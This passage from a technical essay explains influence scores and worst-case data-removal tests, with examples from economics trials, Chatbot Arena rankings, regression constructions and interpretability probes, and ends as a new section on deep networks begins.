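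If several prompts share a template, analysts can give them a single weight. The derivative with respect to that weight is the sum of the prompts' scores, so analysts can sort templates by these sums. Shiffman and colleagues similarly pool the cells from one tissue sample into a single observation. They also extend the derivative to models with settings that depend on the full data set. A probe pipeline needs this extension if it standardises activations using the analysis set.

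### Choosing the quantity to differentiate

The score depends on the finding through the gradient ∇φ, so the same input can have a high score for one finding and a score near zero for another. If the finding is the sign of one of the probe's weights, ∇φ has a 1 in that weight's position and zeros elsewhere. If it is the sign of the probe's component along some vector u, ∇φ is u. Broderick and colleagues also use the lower end of a confidence interval, the estimate minus 1.96 standard errors, to find what would make a result non-significant. The standard error also depends on the weights on the inputs, so the score gains a second term.

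Many findings about concept directions are statements about angles, for example that the direction for truth is nearly the same as the direction for positive sentiment. With u scaled to length one, the cosine and its gradient are

$$\phi = \frac{u'\beta}{\lVert\beta\rVert}, \qquad \nabla\phi = \frac{1}{\lVert\beta\rVert}\left(u - \phi\,\frac{\beta}{\lVert\beta\rVert}\right).$$

If the analyst computed u from some of the same inputs, changing their weights also moves u, and the score must include a term for that. The analyst can measure stability by the cosine between the refitted direction and a separate, fixed direction. The cosine with the original direction doesn't work because it is at its maximum of 1 at the original weights, so its gradient there is zero and every input gets a score of zero.

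Accuracy causes a different difficulty because it changes in jumps. A tiny change in the probe's coefficients usually leaves every classification as it was, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The analyst can use a smooth stand-in instead. Let z_j be the activations of evaluation input j, s_j its label coded as 1 or −1, and σ the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Then

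$$\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j\,z_j'\beta}{\tau}\right)$$

approaches the accuracy on the m evaluation inputs as τ shrinks. At τ = 1 it is the average probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A very small τ isn't ideal, since only the few evaluation inputs next to the decision boundary then contribute to the gradient. For a gap between two layers, each input's score is its score for the first layer's probe minus its score for the second's. The stand-in only serves to pick the inputs to remove, and in the re-run the analyst should measure the real accuracy.

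Some findings are lists, such as the ten most important components of a network, and involve both ranking and a cut-off. Shiffman and colleagues faced this problem with lists of gene sets, which are groups of genes with a related function. They used the scores for single genes in a heuristic that estimates how few cells would change the list. Another option is to compare pairs of items, one inside the list and one outside it, since the top ten changes only if an outside item overtakes an inside one. For each pair, the analyst can differentiate the gap between the two items' scores.

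### Why standard errors miss this fragility

A study might project 10,000 inputs onto a concept direction and find that the mean projection is positive. If the projections are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 1, the standard error of the mean is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so t, the estimate divided by its standard error, is about 5. By the usual standard, this leaves almost no doubt about the sign.

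The values add up to about 500. In a typical sample of this kind, the largest 203 values also add up to about 500, so the mean of the rest is zero or slightly negative. Removing those 203 values, the top 2% of the data, therefore reverses the finding. Removing 203 values at random would typically shift the mean by only about 0.0014.

To see why the two tests disagree, it helps to separate the size of the scores from the shape of their distribution. Broderick and colleagues define the noise as

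$$\hat\sigma_\psi = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (N\psi_i)^2}.$$

For a mean, ψ_i = (x_i − m)/N, where m is the mean, and the noise is the ordinary standard deviation of the values. For many other estimators, including unpenalised regressions, dividing the noise by √N gives a standard error that statisticians already use. If the analyst removes the share α with the largest scores, the predicted change is

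$$\sum_{\text{top }\alpha N}\psi_i = \hat\sigma_\psi\,T_\alpha, \qquad T_\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{top }\alpha N}\frac{N\psi_i}{\hat\sigma_\psi}.$$

The factor T_α, which they call the shape, doesn't depend on the units of the data. Let Δ, the signal, be the change that would overturn the finding, which for a sign is simply the size of the estimate. The two tests then compare the same ratio with different thresholds:

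$$\text{a share } \alpha \text{ is enough if } \frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma_\psi} \le T_\alpha, \qquad \text{the result is not significant if } \frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma_\psi} \le \frac{1.96}{\sqrt N}.$$

As the amount of data grows, the threshold for significance shrinks towards zero, while T_α approaches a positive constant. This is why, in the comparison of layers A and B, more data raised z but left the share of inputs needed to reverse the result at about 1%.

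For α = 1%, Broderick and colleagues give T_α as 0.0266 when the scores follow a normal distribution. Its maximum is about 0.0995, which it reaches when the removed scores are all equal to each other and the remaining scores are all equal to each other. The signal-to-noise ratio in the example is 0.05, so the finding survives removing 1%. For α = 2.1%, T_α is also about 0.05, which agrees well with the exact count of 203.

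Since Δ/σ̂_ψ equals t/√N, an analyst can roughly check whether a finding survives the removal of inputs using only published numbers. With normally distributed scores, a finding survives the removal of 1% of inputs if t is above 0.0266√N, which is 2.66 for 10,000 inputs and 26.6 for a million. This threshold equals 1.96, the cutoff for significance at the 5% level, when N ≈ 5,400. In smaller samples, every significant result also passes the 1% removal test, while in larger samples some significant results fail it.

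Removing a small share of the inputs can also overturn a claim of no effect, such as a report that a probe on layer 3 shows no significant advantage over chance. With enough inputs, removing a fixed small share can always make such a result significant, because the change needed for significance shrinks with 1/√N and the achievable change doesn't. For normally distributed scores, removing 1% of the data is again enough above about 5,400 inputs.

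### Results in economics

The method was most accurate on the Mexican microcredit trial, where removing one household of some 16,500 changes the sign of the estimated effect on profit. The household's score implied that removing it would raise the estimate by 4.95 dollars, and re-running the analysis without it confirmed this. Computing all the scores took a fraction of a second. Broderick and colleagues also examined six other microcredit trials. In all seven, removing less than 1% of the households changed the sign or the significance of the effect on profit.

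A reversal can take few removals because the effect is small compared with the noise, or because a few households have extreme scores. The table separates these two reasons for five of the trials. The last column is an estimate, based on t/√N, of how many removals a reversal would take if the scores were normally distributed.

| Trial | Households (approx.) | Estimate (standard error) | Removals that reversed the sign | Removals needed with normal scores |
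|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 16,500 | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 | 31 |
| Ethiopia | 3,100 | 7.29 (7.89) | 1 | 18 |
| India | 6,800 | 16.72 (11.83) | 6 | 41 |
| Philippines | 1,110 | 66.56 (78.13) | 9 | 11 |
| Mongolia | 960 | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 | 20 |

The small effect explains nearly all of the fragility in the Mongolia and Philippines trials, but not in the Mexico and Ethiopia trials, so anyone using those last two estimates has reason to examine the influential household in each. The largest of the five trials is the most fragile and the smallest is the least, so a large sample alone does not make a result robust.

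None of these five estimates was statistically significant, so their fragility is perhaps unsurprising. The fragility of the Oregon Medicaid study is harder to explain this way. The state allocated places in this public health insurance programme by lottery, and a year later the winners reported better health on all seven measures, in most cases with p-values well below 0.01. For most measures, removing around 0.5% of the respondents, about 100 of 22,000 people, reversed the sign of the effect. Reversing the most robust result, on whether people rated their health as at least good, required removing a little over 1%. Removing just 10 people made the effect on the number of days when poor health did not limit usual activities non-significant.

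Other findings held up much better. Progresa was a Mexican programme of cash transfers to poor households. Reversing its estimated effect on the recipients' consumption required removing 3.6% of the sample in one survey period and 6.6% in a later one. Making the reversed effect significant required removing 6.1% and 9.4%.

The same study estimated whether the transfers raised consumption among households in the same villages that were not poor enough to qualify. Because of concerns about extreme values, it excluded households with consumption above 10,000, all of which were non-poor. Even after this exclusion, the estimates for the non-poor were more fragile than those for the poor. In each of the two periods, removing three households made the effect non-significant, and removing 21 or 30, less than 1% of the non-poor households, reversed its sign.

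Outliers make findings more fragile by raising the noise, so trimming them helps only to the extent that it improves the signal-to-noise ratio. That improvement may be tiny. In the example with 10,000 normal values, cutting everything beyond ±3 removes about 27 values and leaves a standard deviation of 0.99. Reversing the sign then takes about 205 further removals instead of 203.

### Rankings and text classifiers

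Chatbot Arena is a public website where people read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model i beats model j is σ(θ_i − θ_j), where θ_i is model i's score. Bradley–Terry is a logistic regression. The input for each vote is a vector with 1 for model i, −1 for model j and 0 elsewhere, so the influence score derived above applies with λ = 0 and φ = θ_i − θ_j.

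Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied the method to a historical data set of 57,477 votes from the site. Removing two votes, or 0.003%, swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. The paper is inconsistent about which of them led at the start. In both votes, a user had preferred a much lower-ranked model's answer to that of a GPT-4 preview. A language model that Huang and colleagues used to compare the answers picked the GPT-4 preview's both times, so the votes were at least unusual. The paper's printed formula for the score has an extra factor p(1 − p) that the derivation doesn't produce. This doesn't affect the reported reversals, because Huang and colleagues refitted the ranking after each removal.

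When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials, so the lead was narrow enough to upset without a worst-case search. Their other data sets better show why the search is useful. On Search Arena, which compares models that search the web, the leader stayed the same in all 100 random trials, but removing 61 chosen votes out of 24,469 (0.25%) changed it. The result was similar for historical National Basketball Association games, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the leader.

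Changing the ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions with expert annotators, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the carefully designed questions explain the difference. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and MT-bench compares only six models, whose scores may be further apart. The size of the gap clearly matters, since after they deleted all of the runner-up's votes from the Chatbot Arena data, replacing the leader took 38 removals instead of two.

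In Shiffman and colleagues' study of gene activity, removing a single cell out of more than 1,000 changed two or three of the top ten gene sets. Findings that name the top ten components of a network are similar, in that they also select from many candidates and the cut-off may fall between nearly equal scores.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) come closest to probing in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*. They fitted ridge-penalised logistic regressions to five text classification tasks and looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change the prediction for a given text. Half of the classifiers used word counts as inputs, and the other half used representations from the language model BERT, so the latter are effectively probes. The quantity of interest is the predicted probability p_t for that text, whose gradient is p_t(1 − p_t)x_t.

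Yang and colleagues also improved the search by looking for a smaller set within each candidate set. They updated the coefficients as if the candidate set had been removed, recomputed its members' scores and searched among them again. This took 2.3 passes on average and often shrank the set considerably. For film reviews with BERT representations, the average size fell from 484 to 303 examples.

With BERT representations, the search returned a set for 79% of the film reviews, and refitting without the set changed the prediction for 72% of all the reviews. For tweets, the figures were 90% and 68%, so about a quarter of the proposed sets failed when the model was refitted. The search found a set for only 9% of student essays. Some predictions depended on very few training examples. One classifier wrongly rated a positive review as negative, and removing a single negative review from the training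 data corrected it. Both reviews mentioned sex and drugs but otherwise had little in common.

Less confident predictions tended to need fewer removals to overturn, but removing a small set also overturned some confident ones. A small set seems to indicate fragility, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that further, and several different sets may each be enough to change the same prediction.

### The dispute over worst-case removal

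One can object that a worst-case search makes every modest effect look bad. The analyst deletes exactly the data that support the finding, which would count as fraud in an ordinary study, and then reports that the support is gone. No plausible accident would remove exactly the top 203 of 10,000 values. The signal-to-noise condition strengthens the objection. With normally distributed scores, passing the 1% test means only that the effect is larger than 0.027 standard deviations. If an analyst honestly reports that an effect is small, adding that it is fragile tells readers little more.

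Broderick and colleagues accept the mathematics behind this, and their own proofs show that a sufficiently small effect is fragile at any sample size. But they dispute that random sampling is the right standard. Besides the differences between populations already mentioned, some people refuse to answer surveys or can't be found, usually not at random. Standard errors don't account for either problem. The same applies to prompts, because researchers write or select them and almost never draw them at random from the texts that a network will process.

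They also argue that the average may not be what people care about. If a loan programme raised average profit by making one household rich and leaving the others destitute, it would arguably have failed. A farming trial, by contrast, is judged by its total harvest, even if a single plant produced all of it. Most interpretability findings are more like the loan programme, because a finding such as "layer 12 encodes sentiment" is a claim about reviews in general.

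These replies justify running the search, but whether a reversal is a reason for concern depends on which inputs the search finds. In the example with normal values, the decisive inputs have nothing in common except that they are large, so the reversal adds little to knowing that the mean is 0.05 standard deviations above zero. The Mexican result is different because removing one household reversed it, while normally distributed scores would have required removing about 31. An analyst should therefore report the number of removals alongside the number expected from t/√N, and then read the removed inputs.

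A finding can be true even if removing a few inputs overturns it. In the example, 203 removals overturn the finding that the mean is positive, but that finding is true because the normal distribution was constructed with a positive mean. A false finding can also survive the removal of any small set of inputs. If every positive review in a data set is longer than every negative one, a probe that has only learned to detect length will stay highly accurate whichever 1% of the reviews the analyst removes, even though it hasn't learned to detect sentiment.

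When a finding is fragile, Broderick and colleagues doubt that a better estimator will help, because analysts usually choose one with low noise already. The remaining options are to ask a different question or collect different data. For rankings of language models, Huang and colleagues suggest using prompts on which good and bad models give clearly different answers and asking voters how confident they are. For a comparison of layers, the equivalent would be to add inputs on which the two probes are likely to disagree.

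## Why the influences of single inputs do not add up

The search described above scores each input separately and adds up the scores to predict the effect of removing a set of inputs. It can miss a fragile finding if the score of a single input is far too small, or if the individual scores are correct but do not add up to the effect of removing the inputs together. The usual cause of the second problem is masking, in which one influential input hides the effect of another, so that neither looks important alone. Both problems can occur even when fitting a straight line to points in a plane.

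Huang and colleagues compared seven search methods on linear regressions and defined two kinds of failure. Both can occur only when removing some small set of points would change the conclusion. In a failure without re-run, the method predicts that no such set exists. In a failure with re-run, the analyst removes the points the method picked and repeats the analysis, but the conclusion stays the same.

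In a regression on about 130 saltmarsh sparrows, the coefficient for head length was −0.69. The influence scores predicted that removing the top-ranked bird would change it to −0.40, but re-running the regression without that bird gave +0.40. The method therefore detected the sign change only with a re-run.

### An outlier with almost no influence score

In the first of three constructions by Huang and colleagues, 1,000 points scatter around the line y = −x and one more point lies at x = y = 1,000,000. Removing this outlier changes the fitted slope from nearly 1 to nearly −1. Yet an ordinary point has the highest influence score, and removing that point leaves the slope near 1.

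To see why, consider a line through the origin, and place the outlier at (t, t). Let a be the sum of x² over the ordinary points and b the sum of xy. The slope is (t² + b)/(t² + a), and the outlier's influence score is

$$\psi = \underbrace{\frac{t}{t^2+a}}_{\text{leverage-like term}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{t\,(a-b)}{t^2+a}}_{\text{residual}}.$$

Both factors shrink roughly like 1/t. The residual shrinks because the outlier pulls the line almost exactly through itself, and the leverage-like term shrinks because t² dominates its denominator. By the deletion formula, the exact effect is the score divided by 1 − h. Since 1 − h = a/(t² + a) shrinks as fast as the score, the exact effect approaches 1 − b/a rather than zero.

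With a = 1,000 and b = −1,000, an outlier at t = 100 gives a slope of 0.82. The outlier's score predicts that removing it would lower the slope by 0.17, but the actual drop is 1.82. At t = 1,000, the score predicts a drop of 0.002, but the actual drop is 2.00.

A tiny score does no harm if the outlier still ranks first. When Huang and colleagues fitted their data without an intercept, all the scores shrank together, and the re-run gave a slope of −1.03. With an intercept, the ordinary points' scores shrink only like 1/t, so the outlier's score eventually falls below theirs. In this construction, that happens at a distance of roughly 280,000 standard deviations, so the method with re-run fails here only after something like a gross data-entry error. Without re-run, it already fails at 100 standard deviations. Huang and colleagues prove that with several covariates, an ordinary point's score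 can settle at a non-zero value, so an outlier's score may fall below it sooner.

### Amplification and cancellation

Replacing the influence score with the exact effect of each single removal solves the problem of the lone outlier, and in linear regression this takes little extra computation. However, adding up these exact effects can still give the wrong answer. Suppose two points lie at (100, 100), with the same a and b as before. The slope is 0.90. Removing either point lowers it only to 0.82, because the other point keeps the line close to (100, 100). The two effects add up to a drop of 0.17, but removing both points lowers the slope by 1.90, to −1.

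Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this amplification. They trace it to the cross-leverage of two inputs, h_ij = x_i'A⁻¹x_j, which is large when both inputs lie far out in the same direction. Let the quantity of interest be φ = u'β for some fixed vector u, and let Δ_i be its change when input i alone goes. For least squares, removing both inputs changes φ by

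$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)(\Delta_i+\Delta_j) - h_{ij}\,u'A^{-1}(x_ie_j+x_je_i)}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)-h_{ij}^2}.$$

If the cross-leverage is zero, the joint effect is Δ_i + Δ_j. If the cross-leverage is large, the denominator may be close to zero, which makes the joint effect much larger than this sum. For c identical copies of an input, each with leverage h, removing all c has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. This ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. It was 96 for the template with 20 identical prompts in an earlier example.

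The second term in the numerator can also work against the single effects. Removing a set then has less effect than removing only part of it, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation. An invented data set shows how this can mislead a search. Two points lie at (−2, 0), two at (2, 0), one at (2, 6) and one at (−1, 0.25). The slope, fitted with an intercept, is 0.514. Removing (2, 6) changes it to −0.012, removing (−1, 0.25) changes it to 0.5, and removing any other point raises it. A search that ranks points by how much their removal lowers the slope therefore picks (2, 6) and (−1, 0.25). Removing (2, 6) alone reverses the sign of the slope, but removing both points makes the slope exactly 0. This happens because (2, 6) lifts the fitted line above (−1, 0.25). Once (2, 6) is gone, (−1, 0.25) lies above the line and pulls the slope down, so removing it as well raises the slope.

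### A hidden subgroup and a badly conditioned majority

The second construction by Huang and colleagues contains a hidden subgroup. Near x = 0, 1,000 points follow y = −x. Another ten points also trend downward, but they lie around x = 25 and y = 15. The slope of the line fitted to all the data is 0.52 because the ten points lie far above and to the right of the others. Without them, the slope is −0.99.

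Both additive methods, one based on influence scores and the other on exact single effects, selected eight points from the subgroup and two ordinary points as the ten most influential. In the run described in the paper's appendix, removing these ten lowered the slope from 0.586 to only 0.279, because the two remaining members of the subgroup were enough to keep it positive. The methods missed these two because the line passes close to the whole subgroup, so some of its members have residuals that are near zero or of the opposite sign.

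The third construction uses badly conditioned data, meaning data that barely vary in some direction and so hardly determine the coefficient for it. It has 1,000 points whose x-values have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 and whose y-values are pure noise. Ten more points lie around x = −1 and y = −9. The slope is 7.40 with the ten points and −1.04 without them. Both additive methods again chose a mixture of outlying and ordinary points, and the slope's sign didn't change in the re-run.

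The reversed sign means less in this case than in the other two. The true slope among the 1,000 points is zero and the standard error is about 1, so an estimate of −1.04 could easily arise by chance, and another sample might have given a positive slope. The construction shows that the positive slope depends on ten points, but not that the rest of the data support a negative one.

Real data can have the same structure. Huang and colleagues regressed the activity of one gene on that of another in 65,539 mouse cells. The second gene was inactive in 99.5% of them. Removing 172 cells, or 0.26%, changes the slope from 0.536 to −0.003, but the additive methods removed 656 cells and the slope was still 0.355. In a regression of 340 house prices on pool size, removing three houses reverses the sign of the slope, and the additive methods missed this too. This sample is somewhat artificial, since Huang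 and colleagues had removed some of the houses without pools so that three houses would be about 1% of the data.

### Removing one input at a time

The greedy alternative recalculates the effects after every removal:

1. Fit the model and compute the effect of removing each remaining input.
2. Remove the input whose removal moves the quantity of interest furthest in the chosen direction.
3. Refit the model without it and return to step 1.
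4. Stop when the conclusion changes, when no removal helps any more, or when the permitted number of removals is used up.

The greedy search handles many cases of masking. With the pair at (100, 100), after the search removes one of the two points, the exact effect of removing the other is a drop of 1.82. In the cancellation example, the search removes (2, 6), finds that removing (−1, 0.25) would raise the slope again, and leaves that point in. Hu and colleagues prove that the greedy search solves such cancellations for sets of two if the most influential single input belongs to the most influential pair.

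Without this condition, the greedy search can make a mistake in its first step that later steps never undo. In a made-up regression through the origin, ten points lie at (1, −3), one at (1, 20) and two at (10, 10). The slope is 0.90. Removing (1, 20) lowers it to 0.8095 and removing one of the points at (10, 10) lowers it to 0.8108, so the greedy search removes (1, 20). Its best second removal then lowers the slope only to 0.64, whereas removing both points at (10, 10) would have lowered it to −0.91. The search does reverse the sign with a third removal, so the error may matter little in practice. Huang and colleagues remark that an analyst who learns that 3 points out of 10,000 can overturn a finding will be about as worried as one who learns that 2 can.

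Other failures are harder to fix, such as an example by Moitra and Rohatgi that Huang and colleagues discuss. The data lie on two straight lines, and the few decisive points lie exactly on the fitted line. Their residuals are zero, so removing any one of them doesn't change the fit, and greedy search has no basis for choosing them first. This arrangement is adversarial (designed to defeat the method), and Huang and colleagues found no realistic data on which greedy search with exact effects fails.

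Hu and colleagues also compared greedy search with a single ranking on three datasets, using linear regression for the strength of concrete, logistic regression for synthetic waveforms, and a small two-layer neural network for handwritten digits. For every set size they tried, greedy search found sets with a larger average effect and did better on more of the test inputs. Because retraining a neural network gives a somewhat different network each time, they averaged over five networks. They also used approximate influence scores to limit computation. The experiment shows that updating the scores helps even with a neural network, but it does not show how close the resulting sets come to the most influential ones.

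### Optimisers and certified bounds

The remaining methods in the comparison treat the search as an optimisation problem. NetApprox, by Moitra and Rohatgi, tries a finite "net" of candidate coefficients and calculates how little data would have to be removed to reach each one. FH-Gurobi, by Freund and Hopkins, uses the commercial optimiser Gurobi. Its warm-start version first solves an easier problem in which points may be partly removed, and starts from that solution. The table shows which methods found a set within the size limit that reversed the sign when Huang and colleagues refitted the model without it. The limit was one point for the lone outlier and 1% of the data elsewhere. On the sparrows, both versions of FH-Gurobi found sets that reversed the sign, but each set contained four birds and the limit was one. The times are for simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 covariates.

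| Method | One outlier | Hidden subgroup | Poor conditioning | Genes | Houses | Sparrows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | found | 0.03 s |
| Sum of exact single effects | found | failed | failed | failed | failed | found | 0.05 s |
| Greedy, influence scores | failed | found | found | found | found | found | 63 s |
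| Greedy, exact effects | found | found | found | found | found | found | 76 s |
| NetApprox | found | found | found | found | found | failed | 60 min |
| FH-Gurobi | failed | failed | failed | failed | found | failed | 4 min |
| FH-Gurobi, warm start | found | found | found | failed | found | failed | over 1 hour with only 10 covariates |

For least squares, the computation needed for greedy search with exact effects grows with the number of removals, the number of points and, in the implementation that Huang and colleagues analyse, the cube of the number of covariates. A minute or so is worth spending to avoid the failures in the table, but six data sets are a small test, and Huang and colleagues built three of them to make particular methods fail.

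As with the basic search, a re-run can prove that a finding is fragile, but none of the seven methods can prove that it is robust. A certified lower bound can, because it guarantees that at least a certain number of points must be removed before the coefficient can reach zero.

Huang and colleagues describe three such approaches for least squares, by Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), Freund and Hopkins (2023), and Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025). Freund and Hopkins use a spectral algorithm, which analyzes the data more globally than scoring single points does. Rubinstein and Hopkins bound the error of the influence-score approximation. Suppose that, under the approximation, removing any 1% of the data lowers a coefficient from 5 to no lower than 4, and the approximation's error is provably below 3 for every set of that size. Then removing 1% of the data cannot reverse the coefficient's sign.

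These bounds don't identify the influential points, and they may be loose. If the certified minimum is 5 points and the best search needs 50, the true number may be anywhere from 5 to 50. Moitra and Rohatgi proved that finding the exact number takes time that grows like the number of points raised to a power proportional to the number of coefficients. This makes an exact answer infeasible in general for a probe on thousands of activations. Hu and colleagues note that the algorithms of the first two pairs have guarantees only in narrow settings, such as very few dimensions or covariates that take only two values.

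### Estimating the effect of a known group

Sometimes the analyst already knows which group to remove, such as all the prompts from one source, and only wants to avoid refitting the model. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well summed influence scores can replace refitting. They fitted logistic regressions with a ridge penalty to five data sets and formed 1,700 groups in each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. To make the task hard, they mostly chose groups of points that resembled each other or had a large influence on the same test input.

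The sums were often far from the real effects and usually too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order. The rank correlation between the sums and the real effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. It was between 0.77 and 0.86 for naturally occurring groups, each made up of the sentence pairs that one crowdworker wrote for a language data set.

This is compatible with the failures above, because a correlation over 1,700 groups can be high even if the prediction for one group is badly wrong, and a worst-case search looks for one extreme group. Koh and colleagues could not explain why the ranking was so good. Their theory permits much worse results, and they constructed artificial data on which the summed scores have the wrong sign. They predicted the size of each group's effect much more accurately with a one-step Newton estimate for the whole group, which accounts for how the curvature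 of the loss changes when the group is removed, but this requires a new matrix inverse for every group.

Two papers from 2026 try to correct the sum with less work. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of inputs in the group. The term comes from the curvature of the quantity of interest and is large when both inputs shift the coefficients in directions that affect this quantity similarly. In logistic regression, the term for two similar inputs is positive if their labels agree and negative if their labels differ. Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining for groups of similar inputs, on six combinations of data set and model ranging from logistic regression to a nine-layer image network. Adding the term improved the rank correlation with retraining in all six, by as much as 0.67.

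However, this correction doesn't help with Huang and colleagues' three constructions. A regression slope is a linear function of the coefficients, so it has no curvature and the added terms are all zero. The correction suits quantities such as the loss on held-out data, which Heo and colleagues used in their tests.

An earlier correction by Basu, You and Feizi (2020) does apply to slopes. The exact effect of removing a group S from a least-squares fit involves the inverse of I − H_SS, where H_SS contains the leverages and cross-leverages within the group. As Hu and colleagues explain, this inverse equals the infinite series I + H_SS + H_SS² + …. Summed influence scores keep only the first term, and the correction adds the second. For the pair at (100, 100), the whole series multiplies the summed scores by 21, but the first two terms multiply them by only 1.95, so the predicted drop is 0.18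 when the real one is 1.90. The correction therefore works only when the group's leverage is modest. It was also unstable in Heo and colleagues' experiments, where adding it to their own estimate made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note that large effects in opposite directions can sum to nearly zero, so they split the group into clusters of inputs with similar effects. They then choose a weight for each cluster's contribution, accounting for the curvature lost when the group is removed. Even with a single cluster, accounting for this curvature can correct for amplification. In the pair example, the weight is 21, which gives the exact answer.

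On an image-recognition task called Dogfish, going from one cluster to two raised the median R², the share of variation in the measured changes that the predictions explain, from 0.891 to 0.945. On a larger image network it rose from 0.965 to 0.975. These gains are for random groups, in which masking is less of a problem, and the changes were measured with a substitute for retraining called the proximal Bregman response. Choi and colleagues also found that the summed scores tended to be less accurate for groups whose members' scores varied widely, so a wide spread can serve as a rough warning that the sum may be inaccurate.

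### Near-duplicate prompts and high-dimensional activations

The formulas for linear regression apply directly to a ridge probe, although Huang and colleagues did not test probes on language models. Near-duplicate prompts have similar activations and therefore high cross-leverage, so they mask one another. If an activation is zero for nearly every prompt, like the gene that was inactive in 99.5% of cells, the probe's weight on it may depend on a few prompts that we would not find by summing scores.

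A probe's labels are usually 1 and −1, so a single prompt with a huge activation can't make the line steep, as the outlier at 1,000,000 did, but it can shrink the coefficient to almost zero. Huang and colleagues list models with restricted residuals, such as logistic regression, among the cases that still need testing.

Conditioning is a bigger concern for probes than for most regressions in economics, because the activations often have more dimensions than there are prompts. Some directions in activation space then contain no data, and only the penalty λ determines the coefficients there. With a small penalty, the probe fits every label almost perfectly, so every prompt, like the extreme outlier, has a residual and an influence score close to zero.

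Suppose, as an invented example, that the prompts' activations have length one and are at right angles to each other. With λ = 0.01, each prompt has a leverage of 0.99, and its influence score is only 1% of the real effect of removing it. With λ = 1, the score is half the real effect. Because the cross-leverages are zero, the exact effects of removing single prompts add up to the effect of removing them together. But if one prompt has an identical copy, then with λ = 0.01, removing both copies moves the coefficients 202 times as far as removing one.

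The penalty also limits the error from summing scores. Koh and colleagues show that for identical copies of one input, the one-step Newton estimate is at most 1 + σ/λ times the influence score, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty and λ is the penalty's strength. Their version of Dogfish had 1,800 training images and 2,048 features, and many probes likewise have more dimensions than examples. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the summed scores still ranked groups well, and a stronger penalty improved the ranking further. Summed scores are therefore a reasonable first check on a well-regularised probe, but not on one with almost no penalty.

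For a ridge probe, the analyst can avoid most of these problems by running the greedy search over templates instead of single prompts. At each step, the analyst uses the exact formula for removing a group to compute each template's effect, removes the template with the largest effect, and repeats the search on the refitted probe. This removes near-duplicates together, so masking can only occur between templates. Huang and colleagues also recommend plotting leverages and residuals, since a plot would have immediately revealed the extreme points in their examples.

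## Where linear influence measures fail for nonlinear networks

The failures described so far occur in models with a single best fit, which an analyst can refit to check a doubtful influence score. Influence scores would be most useful for studying how a deep network depends on its training set, where retraining to check a score usually takes too much compute. But the mathematics behind the scores is weakest for deep networks, because they have many good fits.

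### What the formula assumes

Let θ stand for a network's parameters, ℓ_i for its loss on training input i, and H for the Hessian of the total training loss. The formula has the same form as for a logistic probe. It predicts that training without input i would have given

$$\hat\theta_{-i} \approx \hat\theta + H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i,$$

and the score ψ_i = −∇φ'H⁻¹∇ℓ_i follows by the chain rule.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) state the conditions that influence functions require in their review, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. The loss must be twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that it has only one minimum, and training must have reached that minimum. The Hessian, H, must be positive definite, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction and H has an inverse. The removal must also change the parameters only slightly, because the formula is a linear approximation.

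A logistic probe with a ridge penalty meets all these conditions except sometimes the last. A deep network usually violates the others too. Its loss has many minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them, at a point where the loss may curve downwards in some directions and be flat in others. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and that a = b = 1 fits the data. Raising a slightly and lowering b to match leaves the product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. The loss has zero curvature in that direction, so H has no inverse.

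To repair this, analysts usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which is computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of the parameters near their current values and so never has negative curvature. They then damp G by adding a small constant δ to the curvature in every direction, and use (G + δI)⁻¹. In a direction with curvature c, damping changes the factor 1/c to 1/(c + δ). With δ = 0.001, this hardly matters where c is 1, but where c is 0.00001 it reduces the factor from 100,000 to about 990.

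Even then, nobody can compute the inverse directly for a large network, because a million parameters give G a trillion entries. Zhu and Cangelosi describe two common approximations, both of which add their own errors. LiSSA approaches the answer in small steps, often thousands. EK-FAC handles each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones.

### A loss with two minima

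An invented model with one parameter, θ, shows what can go wrong. Its total training loss is (θ² − 1)² − 0.1θ, to which one input contributes −0.2θ. The loss is lowest at θ = 1.012 and has a second, higher minimum at θ = −0.987. The Hessian is the second derivative, 12θ² − 4, which is 8.30 at the lowest point.

Removing the input changes the loss term −0.1θ to +0.1θ. The formula predicts that the minimum moves to 1.012 − 0.2/8.30 = 0.988. If training continues from 1.012 without the input, it ends at 0.987, almost exactly as predicted. However, the lowest point of the new loss is at −1.012. A finding that θ is positive would therefore hold after continued training but not at the parameter value that fits the remaining data best. The slope and curvature at 1.012 don't show that this lower minimum exists.

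The minimum that a training run reaches depends on where it starts. With small gradient steps on the full data, every run that starts above −0.025 ends at 1.012. Without the input, a run must start above +0.025 to reach the positive minimum, which is then at 0.987. Removing the input therefore moves the endpoint of a run that starts at 0.5 from 1.012 to 0.987, but a run that starts at 0.01 ends at −1.012 instead of 1.012.

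### Tests from small networks to deep ones

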